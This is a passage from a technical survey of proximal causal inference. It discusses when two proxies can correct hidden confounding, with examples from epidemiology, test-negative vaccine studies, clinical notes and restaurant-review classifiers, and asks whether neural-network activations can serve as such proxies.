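Cui, Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that past mood may affect texting, which would violate the independence assumptions. They simulated this violation with a true effect of −2.0 and the same proxy timing as in the main analysis. With 90 days of data, the average estimate was −2.5, and 99.5% of the confidence intervals contained the true value, but only because they were extremely wide. With 10,000 days, the average estimate was −3.2, and only 10% of the intervals contained the true value, because they had narrowed around a biased estimate.

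Language models that generate text usually process it from left to right, so their activations at one word can't depend on later words. A later sentence could therefore play the same role as tomorrow's pollution, although this is only a proposal, not a published method. For example, the model could score a review immediately after the sentence about the waiter. Z would record whether a later sentence praises the food, and W would come from a sentence before the one about the waiter.

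In this design, the assumption that Z has no direct effect on the output carries over fully, because words the model hasn't processed can't affect its output. That justification doesn't apply to a classifier that processes the whole review before scoring it.

Under either arrangement, the other independence assumptions are less plausible than in the pollution studies. The same person wrote every passage in a review, so a cheerful style could make the passages correlated even among reviews that praise the food equally. The diner may also have rewritten the opening after deciding to praise the waiter, whereas in the pollution studies, later events cannot change the previous day's deaths. Chatbot conversations also share a problem with the texting study, because a user's next message often responds to the model's last answer.

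### COVID-19 vaccines and the people who get tested

Some datasets contain only cases that passed through a filter, which can itself create bias. One example is the test-negative design, a standard way to study vaccines outside of trials. Researchers recruit people who seek care and get tested for an infection, often because they have symptoms. They then compare vaccination rates between those who test positive and those who test negative. Vaccine effectiveness is one minus the risk ratio, which is the risk of infection with the vaccine divided by the risk without it. For a rare infection, the odds ratio from this comparison is close to the risk ratio.

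The design is meant to make the groups more alike. People who readily see doctors are more likely to get vaccinated and may also take more precautions against infection. Restricting the study to people who sought care removes some of this difference, but they can still vary in how readily they seek it. Infection and readiness to seek care also both affect whether someone gets tested, so looking only at tested people can create a new association between the two.

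A made-up example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a vaccine does nothing. Of 10,000 people who see doctors readily, 80% have had it, compared with 20% of 10,000 people who avoid doctors. Exactly 10% of each group catch the virus, whether or not they have had the vaccine, so there is no confounding in the population. Among those who see doctors readily, 90% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people get tested. Among those who avoid doctors, the figures are 50% and 1%. The tested people are then:

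| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 820 | 580 |
| Test negative | 738 | 252 |

The odds ratio is (820/580)/(738/252) = 0.48, so a useless vaccine appears to be 52% effective.

If the researchers knew who avoided doctors, they could correct this by weighting each positive case by one divided by the share of that person's group with the same vaccination status. The weights are 1.25 for the common status in each group and 5 for the rare one. The weighted number of positive cases is then 1,400 with the vaccine and 1,400 without it, which gives the correct risk ratio of 1. The correction works because infected people in the same group are equally likely to get tested whether or not they are vaccinated. The study therefore misses the same share of vaccinated and unvaccinated cases in each group, and the loss cancels out of the ratio.

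Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, replace these unknown weights with a treatment bridge, the function q of the treatment-side proxy. They estimate q from people who tested negative. When the infection is rare, these people have nearly the same vaccination rate as everyone else with the same U and X.

The study applied the method to patients of the University of Michigan Health System between April and December 2021. The main suspected confounder was how readily people seek care. Z was immunization visits before December 2020, when no COVID-19 vaccine was available. Those earlier vaccines were unlikely to protect against COVID-19, but people who got them may also have been quicker to see a doctor. W was whether a patient had at least one of several conditions that COVID-19 vaccination should not affect,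 such as an injury, skin inflammation or acid reflux. The analysis also adjusted for age, sex, race, other illnesses and the month of the test.

Both proxies suggested hidden bias. Earlier immunization predicted COVID-19 infection and the control conditions, even after adjustment for vaccination and the covariates. The standard estimate of vaccine effectiveness was 95.8% (95% confidence interval 95.1% to 96.5%), and the two-proxy estimate was 94.0% (92.1% to 95.4%; p = 0.003 for the difference). The correction raises the estimated risk for vaccinated people from 4.2% to 6.0% of the risk for unvaccinated people.

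Li and colleagues note that the corrected figure is closer to the results of randomized trials, which found efficacy of 94% for Moderna's vaccine and 95% for Pfizer's. This is modest support for the correction, since the trials took place in 2020, with different participants and earlier variants of the virus.

A critic could also question the assumption about testing. If vaccinated people have milder symptoms and so don't get tested, the vaccine will look better than it is. Li and colleagues describe a version of their method that allows vaccination to affect testing, but it requires that W not affect testing. That would fail if hospitals routinely tested patients who came in with injuries. The large coefficient in the estimated bridge also suggests considerable extrapolation. The bridge stands in for one divided by a probability, but among unvaccinated patients its coefficient on earlier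 immunization was 235, with a standard error of 90.

Datasets of language model prompts can be filtered in a similar way, for example if a company keeps only the conversations that users report because of the model's answer, the topic or both. An analyst studying whether a labeled concept makes harmful answers more likely would face the same selection problem. The argument that selection cancels out still holds if the labeled concept affects reporting only through the answer. It fails if the concept makes users more likely to report a conversation regardless of the answer. Unlike the Michigan researchers, the analyst can also run the model on unfiltered prompts.

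Two other assumptions have less support for neural networks. The method requires the outcome to be rare, at least when the effect isn't zero. Harmful answers may be rare enough, but favorable review scores are not. Li and colleagues also assume that vaccination multiplies the risk by the same factor at every level of the hidden confounder. The equivalent assumption can easily fail for a network whose scores have an upper limit.

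### Where credible proxies come from

The strongest choices of proxy in these studies rest on facts that do not depend on the data. One is time order, since today's pollution cannot affect yesterday's deaths. Biology can also rule out an effect, as in a study of contaminated water in rural India described by Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen. *E. coli* in the water can cause diarrhea but is unlikely to cause a cough, so the study used respiratory symptoms as a negative control outcome. These symptoms rose with contamination about as much as diarrhea did, which suggests that confounding explained at least part of the link between contamination and diarrhea.

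Using separate measuring instruments also makes two proxies less likely to share errors. In Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues' examples from HIV treatment, Z could include a count of immune cells, which doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe drugs, and W could include a questionnaire about memory and thinking. A laboratory mistake in the cell count won't change a patient's answers to the questionnaire. The SUPPORT proxies lacked this protection because all four came from blood tests.

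A neural network's design is the closest equivalent to biology in these studies. We can be more certain that a text classifier ignores photos than we can be of a biological claim about a vaccine. But the design rules out only direct effects, just as biology can't show that people with injuries are otherwise like everyone else. Separate instruments are harder to find for a network, because all signals taken from one review share its wording.

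When an analyst can't be sure that the treatment leaves W unchanged, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen suggest asking how large the treatment's effect on W would have to be to change the conclusion. They apply this to smoking during pregnancy, where A is the mother's smoking, Y is the baby's birthweight, Z is the father's smoking and W is the child's body mass index at age seven. If the mother's smoking changes the child's body mass index by d units, its effect on birthweight is −136 − 91d grams. For that effect to be zero, the mother's smoking would have to lower the child's body mass index by 1.5 units, which is implausible because researchers suspect that maternal smoking raises it.

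The same calculation works for the restaurant reviews. Suppose service praise itself raises by d the probability that a diner ticks the box recommending a dish. The observed data then imply that service praise changes the score by 0.10 + 0.714d, which is 0.136 if d is 0.05. The true effect would be zero only if service praise made diners 14 percentage points less likely to recommend a dish.

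## Whether measurements from a network can serve as valid proxies

The photo and the tick box are separate from the text of the review, so the classifier never processes them. Many datasets contain only text, so an analyst might look for proxies among the network's own activations. A single layer can contain thousands of activations, some of which are almost certainly related to food praise.

But the proxies also have to satisfy the two independence assumptions, and measurements from a network tend to violate both.

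### Two probes on one activation vector

An analyst could apply two food probes to the same activations and use one reading as W and the other as Z. These reviews lack the food labels needed to train a probe, but the analyst could use probes trained on another dataset. To be valid proxies, the two readings would have to be unrelated among reviews with the same food praise.

Two thermometers make small, unrelated random errors, but a trained network has no such randomness, so a probe's errors vary between reviews only because the reviews differ. If a diner calls the cocktails "delicious" and never mentions the food, both probes may register food praise. A sarcastic remark about the chef could also cause errors in both. Their errors would be independent only if the probes responded to different aspects of the text and those aspects varied independently among reviews with the same food praise.

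Even a small overlap in the probes' errors can substantially change the estimated effect. Suppose the probes have the same error rates as the tick box and the photo. With independent errors, both probes would register food praise in 72% of the reviews that praise the food and in 6% of the others. If shared errors raised those figures to 77.6% and 11.6%, the two-proxy formula would give an effect of 0.25 instead of 0.10.

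This happens because the formula uses the association between the proxies to work out how strongly W responds to food praise. When both probes make the same mistake, the formula counts their agreement as a response to food praise. The slope of the bridge then comes out too small (0.357 instead of 0.714), and the correction removes too little of the bias. For the running example, the estimate is

0.40 − 0.30s,

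where s is the share of the proxies' covariance, among reviews with the same service label, that comes from food praise. (Covariance measures how much two variables rise and fall together.) In this case s is one half, so half of the bias remains. If both probes always gave the same reading as W, the formula would reduce to ordinary adjustment for W, which gives 0.28.

Z also has to be unrelated to the score among reviews with the same food and service praise, but the network computes the score from its activations, so whatever Z measures may contribute to it. Some activations carry information that the network doesn't use, as Huang and Chang found in their image model. These have no direct effect on the output, but one can still be an invalid Z. If exclamation marks raise both the probe's reading and the score, Z will predict the score even among reviews with the same praise. For Z to be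 valid, its errors must come only from aspects of the text that don't affect the score.

W must be unrelated to service praise among reviews with the same food praise. The activations also encode service praise, and a food probe trained on a dataset in which food and service praise tend to occur together will probably respond a little to both.

### How much small violations change the estimate

The sensitivity calculation for the tick box also works in reverse. If service praise raises the probability that W equals 1 by 0.05, the formula counts the extra 1s as extra food praise, and the estimate falls to 0.10 − 0.714 × 0.05 = 0.064. The table shows how other violations change the estimate when the true effect is 0.10.

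| Violation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| Service praise raises W by 0.05 | 0.064 |
| Service praise raises W by 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Z adds 0.05 directly to the score | 0.031 |
| Z adds 0.10 directly to the score | −0.039 |
| Shared errors make up half of the covariance between W and Z | 0.250 |

A direct effect of Z on the score biases the estimate more than a leak of the same size into W. The two-proxy formula weights the scores with Z = 1 by −0.0875 for reviews that praise the service and by 1.3 for the others. If Z adds 0.05 to the score, the estimated average falls by 0.004 with service praise and rises by 0.065 without it.

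Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, derive a general formula for linear models with one proxy of each kind. The bias is the sum of two terms. An invalid Z contributes

± β_Z · sd(Z*) / sd(A*),

where β_Z is Z's direct effect on the output, and Z* and A* are what remains of Z and A after subtracting their best linear predictions from Ŵ. In the running example this equals −1.39β_Z, which agrees with the table. An invalid W contributes

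β_U (φ_W γ_U − γ_W φ_U) · (1 − R²) var(W) var(U) / [cov(W, Z) var(A) − cov(W, A) cov(Z, A)].

Here β_U, γ_U and φ_U are the effects of U on the output, on A and on Z. The effects of W on A and on Z are γ_W and φ_W, which should both be zero, and R² is the share of the variation in W that U explains. (In this model W comes before A and may influence it, whereas in the table A influences W.)

If the network's output does not depend on U, then β_U is zero and an invalid W causes no bias, but an invalid Z still does. An invalid W also causes no bias if it measures U perfectly. The biases from W's links to A and to Z can partly cancel, so removing only one of these links could increase the total bias.

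Weak proxies magnify these errors. If photos accompanied 60% of the reviews that praise the food and 50% of the others, instead of 80% and 30%, a direct effect of 0.05 would move the estimate from 0.10 to −0.36. In *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024) derive the bias for proxies that miss part of the confounder, but they assume that Z has no direct effect on the outcome and that A has none on W.

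Methods that rest on different assumptions can give incompatible estimates from the same data. Huang and McCartan reanalyzed a study of whether secret-police surveillance in communist Poland made people less likely to protest individually, for example by refusing to work on Saturdays. Z was the number of local priests who secretly cooperated with the police, and W was whether Russia had once occupied the area. Ordinary adjustment gave an effect of −0.30 standard deviations, an instrumental-variable analysis −0.81, and the two-proxy method −0.63. All three were statistically significant, so the standard errors couldn't show which assumptions were wrong. Huang and McCartan propose comparing robustness values, which measure how badly each method's assumptions would have to be violated to produce a given bias.

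### Layers, features, passages and related labels

Taking the two readings from different layers doesn't make their errors independent. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so a phrase that causes an error in a probe at layer 6 can also cause one in a probe at layer 10. The order of the layers also can't replace the order of days in the pollution studies, because every layer comes before the output and can affect it.

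Features from a sparse autoencoder are attractive as proxies because the autoencoder finds them without food labels. An analyst might choose one feature that is active on remarks about flavor and another active on remarks about dessert. Both still come from one activation vector, so their errors can be positively related. Their errors can also be negatively related, because training favors describing a layer with few active features, and when one feature covers a remark, a similar feature may stay inactive. The formula would then overcorrect. If this canceled a quarter of the covariance that food praise creates between the proxies, the estimate would fall from 0.10 to zero. Picking the features that best predict the score would make matters worse, because it would favor those with a direct effect on the score.

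An analyst could make the proxies more independent by running one probe on the opening of a review and another on the ending. The network would have to process each passage separately, because if it processed the whole review at once, the activations at the last words would also depend on the first. But if the classifier scores the full review, the passage used to measure Z still affects the score. The analyst could delete that passage before scoring, although the attribution would then describe how the classifier treats shortened reviews. Another option is to use text beyond the classifier's length limit, which can't affect the output, but few restaurant reviews are that long. These approaches are proposals rather than published methods.

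Labels of related concepts don't depend on the network. Annotators who didn't label comments about the food may have labeled complaints about the price or praise for large portions. If the classifier responds to such remarks, these labels could serve only as W. But a generous diner may praise both the portions and the waiter, which would link W to A even among diners who say the same about the food. Having different people label A and W would at least remove any link that comes from the annotators.

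### Two texts and two language models

*Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) presents the closest published method, which takes its proxies from text instead of activations. The method is for studies in which an important confounder is missing from the structured data but written records may mention it. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could be such a confounder in a hospital study comparing clot-busting drugs with blood thinners after a stroke, because it could affect both the choice of drug and the result.

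The method selects two notes about each patient, such as a nursing note and a heart ultrasound report. It then uses a different language model on each note to classify whether the patient is likely to have the condition. Both models are zero-shot classifiers, meaning they receive no labeled examples of the task. Their yes-or-no outputs become the proxies Z and W in a two-stage regression.

Chen and colleagues prove that several simpler designs fail. Adjusting for one model's answer as if it were the diagnosis generally leaves bias unless the model is always right. Notes written after treatment can reflect the treatment or its outcome, so proxies from them can violate the assumptions about A and Y. Taking both answers from one note links W and Z through the note's wording, even among patients with the same diagnosis. The same argument applies to two probes on one activation vector. Using one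 model on two notes is valid in theory, provided the notes are related only through the diagnosis and the measured covariates.

The tests of these claims used artificial data with a true effect of 1.3. Each "text" was a set of four numbers that depended partly on U. One model was a logistic regression trained on the true values of U, and the other was a cutoff on one of the four numbers.

| Source of the proxies | Odds ratio between W and Z (95% interval) | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
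|---|---|---|
| Two texts, one model | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 (1.209 to 1.394) |
| Two texts, two models | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 (1.273 to 1.425) |
| One text, one model | about 10¹⁶ | 1.430 (1.405 to 1.495) |
| One text, two models | 7.90 to 8.41 | 1.407 (1.376 to 1.479) |

With a single text, adding a second model reduced the bias only from 0.130 to 0.107. Most of the shared error came from the text, which suggests that two different probes on the same activations may be poor proxies.

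### The odds-ratio check

Chen and colleagues recommend testing the proxies before estimating any effect, and the table shows the odds ratios from this test. The odds ratio is the odds that W equals 1 when Z equals 1, divided by the odds that W equals 1 when Z equals 0, after adjustment for the measured covariates. A value of 1 means the proxies are unrelated, so at least one of them probably carries no information about U. A very high value suggests that they are related through something besides U. The analyst sets an upper limit in advance (Chen and colleagues used 2) and proceeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies between 1 and that limit.

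Chen and colleagues applied the check to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The notes, diagnoses and demographic data were real, but the researchers generated the treatment and the outcome so they would know the true effect. They hid one diagnosis at a time and asked two language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, about it. Because they knew the hidden diagnoses, they could also calculate the odds ratio among patients with the same diagnosis, which should be 1.

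| Hidden diagnosis | Notes | One model, same diagnosis | Two models, same diagnosis | Two models, observed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis | Heart ultrasound, radiology | 1.626 | 1.085 | 1.372 to 1.995 |
| Heart failure | Heart ultrasound, nursing | 2.068 | 1.156 | 1.152 to 1.376 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | Radiology, nursing | 2.350 | 1.328 | 2.050 to 2.663 |

When FLAN-T5 answered both questions using different notes, its answers were clearly related even among patients with the same diagnosis. Most of that association disappeared with a second model. Chen and colleagues suspect that FLAN-T5 relied on its general training and gave similar answers whatever the note said. Two probes trained on the same data could share such a tendency even if they processed separate passages.

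The first two settings passed the check with two models, and their estimates had low bias. The third setting failed the check. An unrecorded illness, such as lung cancer, affected both the radiology notes and the nursing notes in some of its cases. A test with hypertension also failed, probably because the models' accuracy was only 49% and 52%. Adjusting directly for FLAN-T5's answer produced a large bias in all three settings in the table.

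The result of the check depends heavily on the limit. In the running example, the photo and the tick box satisfy every assumption, but their odds ratio is 4.4, so a limit of 2 would reject them. Accurate proxies agree often because both are usually right. Weak proxies can pass even when their association comes mostly from shared errors. Suppose each one equals 1 in 60% of the reviews that praise the food and 40% of the others, and shared errors raise the probability that both equal 1 by two percentage points in each group. The odds ratio is only 1.6, but the estimated effect is 0.33. To set the limit well, the analyst would need to know how accurate the proxies are, which is hard to measure without labels for U.

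### When the text itself causes the outcome

Chen and colleagues also assume that the notes affect nothing except W and Z. *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a note. An embedding computed years later did not affect which drug the doctor chose or how the patient recovered. This argument fails in concept attribution because the classifier computes its score from the text, and the embeddings may be steps in that computation.

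Z should therefore come from a text that the classifier doesn't process. Suppose two people at the same table each review the restaurant, and the classifier scores only one of the reviews. Z could be a language model's answer about the food in the unscored review, and W could be the tick box filled in by the diner whose review is scored. The two diners also shared a room, so the analyst would need to adjust for remarks about the ambiance and anything else from the evening that might affect the score.

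With this design, the assumptions are more plausible if U is the diner's opinion of the food, which influences both the text and the tick box, than if U is the food praise in the review. A scored diner who loved the food may not mention it, yet the companion may still praise it and the diner may still tick the box. Z and W would then be associated even among reviews with the same food praise. Adjusting for the diner's opinion would also block the backdoor path, as long as diners with the same opinion don't write more about the food when they praise the service. Ringlein and colleagues point out that any one of several variables along a path can be enough to remove the confounding, and they consider a specific definition of U essential for judging the other assumptions.

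A measurement that doctors use when choosing a treatment may be a good treatment proxy (Z) but is unlikely to be a good outcome proxy (W). An event after the outcome can serve as Z only if the outcome doesn't affect it, so a diner's reply to a published score would be a poor choice when the score is the outcome.

### Concepts and proxies in one causal graph

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) also combines concepts with proxies, but its purpose is to make a predictor from one hospital work at another, where hidden subgroups of patients are more or less common. In its graph, X is the patient's record, C is a concept such as a doctor's note on how far an infection has spread, Y is the disease, and W is a proxy such as the region where the patient lives. The hidden subgroup U influences all four. X affects Y only through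 C, and W is related to the other variables only through U.

The method needs all four variables at the first hospital but only X at the second. For discrete data, it uses a matrix calculation adapted from Kuroki and Pearl to recover how each subgroup behaves, then reweights the subgroups by how common each is at the second hospital. X and W need at least as many values as there are subgroups.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering the subgroups by solving for a bridge:

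E[Y | C = c, X = x] = E[h(W, c) | C = c, X = x].

This is the equation for the outcome bridge, with C in place of the treatment and X in place of Z. Only the frequencies of the subgroups differ between the hospitals, so the same bridge works at both. The prediction for patients with a given X is the average of the bridge over W and C at the second hospital, so the method needs data on W and C there. Tsai and colleagues also describe a version without concepts, which uses data from several hospitals and W from the new one. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) extends the multi-hospital approach to cases where some subgroups can't be distinguished using the proxies.

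These methods predict a real label in a new population rather than estimate how a concept affects a network's output. X can serve as Z only if it is independent of the label Y given C and U, and replacing the label with the network's output would undermine this central assumption. A disease may depend on a patient's record only through a few clinical concepts, but a classifier computes its score from the record itself. If any aspect of the text affected the score but was missing from C and U, X would be invalid as a proxy.

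### Estimators that tolerate invalid proxies

An analyst with many candidate proxies may not need all of them to be valid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) uses the fact that every valid Z implies the same slope for the bridge. In a linear model, the analyst regresses the output on A and all the candidates, then does the same for W. Dividing a candidate's coefficient in the output regression by its coefficient in the W regression gives an estimate of the slope. In the running example, a valid candidate gives 0.714, whereas one that adds 0.05 directly to the score would by itself give about 0.92.

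Suppose four candidates have coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for W and 1, 2, 3 and 8 for the output. The ratios of the output coefficients to the W coefficients are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the last candidate stands out. If the output coefficients were 1, 2, 6 and 8, the ratios would be 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the analyst could not tell from the data which pair was valid. The method starts from the median ratio, then finds the candidates with direct effects using a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and keeps those candidates in the model as ordinary covariates. When the validity of W is also in doubt, the analyst repeats the procedure with each candidate W and takes the median of the estimated effects.

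In *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies*, the analyst states that at least γ of the K candidates for Z are valid, without saying which. The valid candidates don't have to be a majority. The method then uses only patterns in A and Z that average to zero at every value of the candidates that might be invalid, so whatever those candidates contribute to the output by themselves averages out. If the analyst repeats the analysis with different values of γ, the estimates should agree, apart from sampling error, as long as γ doesn't exceed the true number of valid candidates.

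| Method | Valid candidates for Z | Valid candidates for W |
|---|---|---|
| Standard two-proxy method | All | All |
| Rakshit and colleagues, one trusted W | More than half | The one in use |
| Rakshit and colleagues, several possible W | More than half | More than half |
| *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference* | At least γ of K | All |

These methods suit candidates that fail for different reasons. They are poorly suited to a thousand features from one layer, which all depend on the same text and may share errors with W. If shared errors made up half of every candidate's covariance with W, each candidate alone would give a slope of 0.357 and an effect of 0.25, so the median effect would also be 0.25.

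García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, make the general point that comparing analyses can reveal differences between their biases but not a bias they all share. They treat each division of variables into Z and W as a separate causal hypothesis, and warn that many such divisions don't amount to many independent sources of evidence.

Swapping the two proxies in the running example reveals some problems but not others. If the photo adds 0.05 directly to the score, using it as Z gives 0.031, but using it as W gives the correct 0.10, because W may affect the output. This disagreement would alert the analyst to a problem. The two arrangements would also disagree if service praise affects the tick box, which is then invalid as W but valid as Z. If half of the proxies' covariance comes from shared errors, however, both arrangements give the same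 wrong answer, exactly 0.25.

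## Whether proxies carry enough information about all unlabeled concepts

Even if two proxies have independent errors, they can leave part of the bias in place if they reflect only some of the unlabeled concepts. Diners who praise the service may also be more likely to praise the ambiance, and remarks about the ambiance may raise the score too. A photo of a dish and a box recommending a dish are related to praise for the food, but probably not to remarks about the ambiance.

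### Three kinds of completeness

The usual assumption that rules this problem out is statistical completeness. Interpretability researchers also use the word "completeness" for two other properties.

| Property | What has to be complete | How it could fail for the restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical completeness | The information that a proxy carries about U | Photos of dishes are unrelated to remarks about the ambiance |
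| Concept-set coverage | The list of labeled concepts | Annotators labeled service and noise, but not food |
| Circuit completeness | The set of network components in a proposed mechanism | The mechanism leaves out a component that also responds to food praise |

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behavior. To test whether it is complete, they can disable the same components in the circuit and in the full network, then check whether the two still behave alike. A circuit can pass this test even if nobody can name the concepts its components respond to.

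With full concept-set coverage, an analyst could adjust for the concept labels directly. The two-proxy method is meant for datasets without that coverage, but it still requires the two proxies together to reflect every unlabeled concept that affects the output and is associated with A.

### Counting the levels of the unlabeled concepts

In Miao and colleagues' matrix formula, each proxy needs at least as many values as U has levels. If food praise and ambiance praise are both unlabeled, U stands for the pair, which has four levels: both, food only, ambiance only and neither. A photo is either present or absent, so it sorts the reviews with a given service label into two groups. A function of U has four values, but requiring it to average to zero in each group imposes only two conditions. Many non-zero functions meet both, so completeness fails.

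The number of levels grows quickly with the number of hidden concepts. CEBaB's labels have three values, so two hidden aspects have nine levels. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 levels, and the matrix P(W|Z,a) would need over a million entries for each value of A, far more than the number of texts in CEBaB.

Linear models need far fewer proxies. Kallus and colleagues show that if the hidden concepts' effects add up, the number of numerical proxies on each side has to match the number of concepts rather than the number of combinations. Ten proxies on each side could be enough for ten concepts. But the effects will not add up this way in a network whose scores have an upper limit.

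A proxy can have many values and still carry too little information about U. A five-star rating of the food has five values, but if it depends only on whether a diner praised the food, it can distinguish only two levels of U. The length of a diner's remarks about the food may fail to separate people who loved a meal from people who hated it, because both may write at length. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026) prove in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* that completeness fails for noisy proxies of this kind, which have the same average for different values of the confounder.

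### When the data check passes and the answer is wrong

A small extension of the running example shows what happens when the proxies miss a concept. The example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose half of all reviews praise the ambiance (V = 1), independently of whether they praise the food. Ambiance praise adds 0.15 to the score, so the average score is 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.5U + 0.15V, where U is still food praise alone. The probability that a review praises the service now depends on both concepts:

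| | Praises the ambiance | Does not praise the ambiance |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does not praise the food | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Averaged over ambiance, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as before. The photo Z and the tick box W still depend only on food praise. The only observed quantities that change are the scores:

| Service praised? | Photo? | Share with W = 1 | Average score |
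|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Yes | No | 0.573 | 0.664 |
| No | Yes | 0.480 | 0.454 |
| No | No | 0.247 | 0.297 |

The invertibility check passes as before, because the gaps in the share with W = 1 are still 0.267 and 0.233. The slope of the bridge is 0.180/0.267 = 0.674 with service praise and 0.157/0.233 = 0.674 without it. Averaging the bridge over all reviews gives 0.6484 with service praise and 0.5016 without it, so the estimated effect is 0.147. The correct averages are 0.625 and 0.525, and the true effect is still 0.10.

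The formula corrects fully for food praise but not at all for ambiance praise. Among reviews that praise the food, 56% of those that praise the service also praise the ambiance, compared with 25% of the others. Among reviews that don't praise the food, the shares are 75% and 44%. Before rounding, the gap is 31.25 percentage points in both groups, so the error in the estimate is 0.15 × 0.3125 = 0.047.

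The raw difference in this example is 0.43, so the proxies still removed most of the bias. But a partial correction can also increase bias. If ambiance praise had biased the raw difference downward about as much as food praise biased it upward, the two biases would have nearly canceled, and correcting for food praise alone would have left the downward bias in place.

None of the usual checks would reveal the problem. The treatment bridge, the doubly robust formula, and swapping the two proxies all give 0.147 as well. Adding any number of proxies for food praise would still give 0.147, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in that estimate.

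If U stands for food praise alone, the assumption of no further confounding is false, and if it stands for both food praise and ambiance praise, completeness is false. There is also no true outcome bridge, because W is unrelated to ambiance praise, so no function of W can reproduce the 0.15 that ambiance praise adds to the score. Kallus and colleagues warn that solving both observable bridge equations is not enough, and here both equations have solutions that give the wrong effect.

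The solution is to find proxies for ambiance praise too, such as a photo of the dining room and a box that recommends the decor. The two boxes have four possible combinations, as do the two photos, so the matrix becomes four by four. If the new proxies also satisfy the independence assumptions, the formula gives 0.10. But an analyst who hasn't thought of ambiance has no reason to look for these proxies, and nothing in the data would show that they are needed.

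### Whether a bridge exists

If Z is complete, any function that solves the observable equation is a true bridge, but completeness does not guarantee that such a function exists. Bozkurt and colleagues discuss the conditions for completeness and for the existence of a bridge separately in their 2026 paper.

Kallus and colleagues point out that when proxies take a limited number of values, a bridge always exists if W can distinguish all the levels of U, and sometimes exists even if it can't.

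For continuous proxies, Miao and colleagues use a requirement known as Picard's condition. Imagine splitting the average score, as a function of Z, into a series of patterns that runs from a gentle slope to rapid wiggles. If h(W) contains the nth pattern at size 1, averaging over W shrinks it to size λₙ. To match a pattern of size sₙ in the scores, h therefore has to contain it at size sₙ/λₙ. Picard's condition is that

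Σ (sₙ/λₙ)² is finite.

For instance, if W and Z are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, λₙ equals 0.5ⁿ, so the fifth pattern shrinks by a factor of 32 and the tenth by a factor of about 1,000. A bridge exists only if the rapid patterns in the scores are even smaller.

Some network outputs would violate this condition. Suppose U is the strength of a diner's praise, W is a reading of U with normally distributed errors, and the classifier's output jumps from "unfavorable" to "favorable" at a certain strength. Averaging any function of W over the errors gives a result that changes smoothly with U, so no bridge can match the jump. An estimation procedure would still return some function h from a finite sample. The analyst could reduce this problem by explaining the score the network computes before choosing a label, because that score usually changes more gradually.

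### Why weak proxies make estimates unstable

A bridge can exist and still be hard to estimate. In the original example, without ambiance, photos accompany 80% of the reviews that praise the food and 30% of the others. If sampling error changes the gap in average scores between reviews with and without photos by 0.01 at both levels of A, the estimated effect moves by about 0.02. If the photo rates were 60% and 50%, the same error would move the estimate by about 0.09. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error would then be roughly 0.16 instead of 0.035, and the analyst would need about 21,000 reviews to restore the original precision.

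Vlassis, Hebda and colleagues (2020), in *On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders*, suggest checking the condition number of P(W|Z,a), which measures how much inverting the matrix can magnify errors. In their simulations, the condition number rose when the proxies were only weakly related to the confounder and when the confounder had a very strong effect on the treatment. They use 30 as a cutoff but call it somewhat arbitrary. In the original example, the larger of the two condition numbers is 4.6. With the weaker photo it is 27, which would narrowly pass despite the large standard error. In the example with ambiance it is again 4.6, because the check uses only the proxies and A.

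*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* measures the strength of the proxies by κ, the smallest singular value of a matrix that links functions of Z to functions of W. When κ is near zero, very different bridges fit the data almost equally well. The error bound for each estimated bridge grows in proportion to 1/κ. In the doubly robust formula, the bias is an average of the product of the two bridges' errors, so multiplying their error bounds gives a bias bound that grows with 1/κ². The paper proves that, for its estimators, the bias grows only with 1/κ. In one numerical example, the actual bias was 11.00, the 1/κ bound was 20.97, and the 1/κ² bound was 571.75.

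The paper also constructs confidence bands for a treatment's effect on each quantile of the outcome, such as the median. The bands were meant to contain the true effects at least 95% of the time, and in simulations they did so 99.8% to 100% of the time, compared with 68.4% to 89.2% for a standard method. They were about 20% wider than bands that used knowledge an analyst wouldn't have. Such bands could accurately reflect the uncertainty from weak proxies for food praise, but they don't account for an unlabeled concept that the proxies miss altogether.

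### When a network has more concepts than dimensions

A layer with thousands of activations may still provide too few proxies for all the unlabeled concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions. It does this by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which interpretability researchers call superposition.

A layer with only two dimensions could represent praise for the food, the ambiance and the price as directions 120 degrees apart. These three directions add up to zero, so a review that praises all three would have the same activations as a review that praises none, and no proxy computed from this layer could distinguish them.

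This arrangement works well for concepts that rarely occur together. If each review praised at most one of the three, the four possible cases would all have different activations, and a proxy could in principle distinguish them. But diners who enjoyed their evening may praise several things at once, so superposition could lose information in the reviews that create the confounding.

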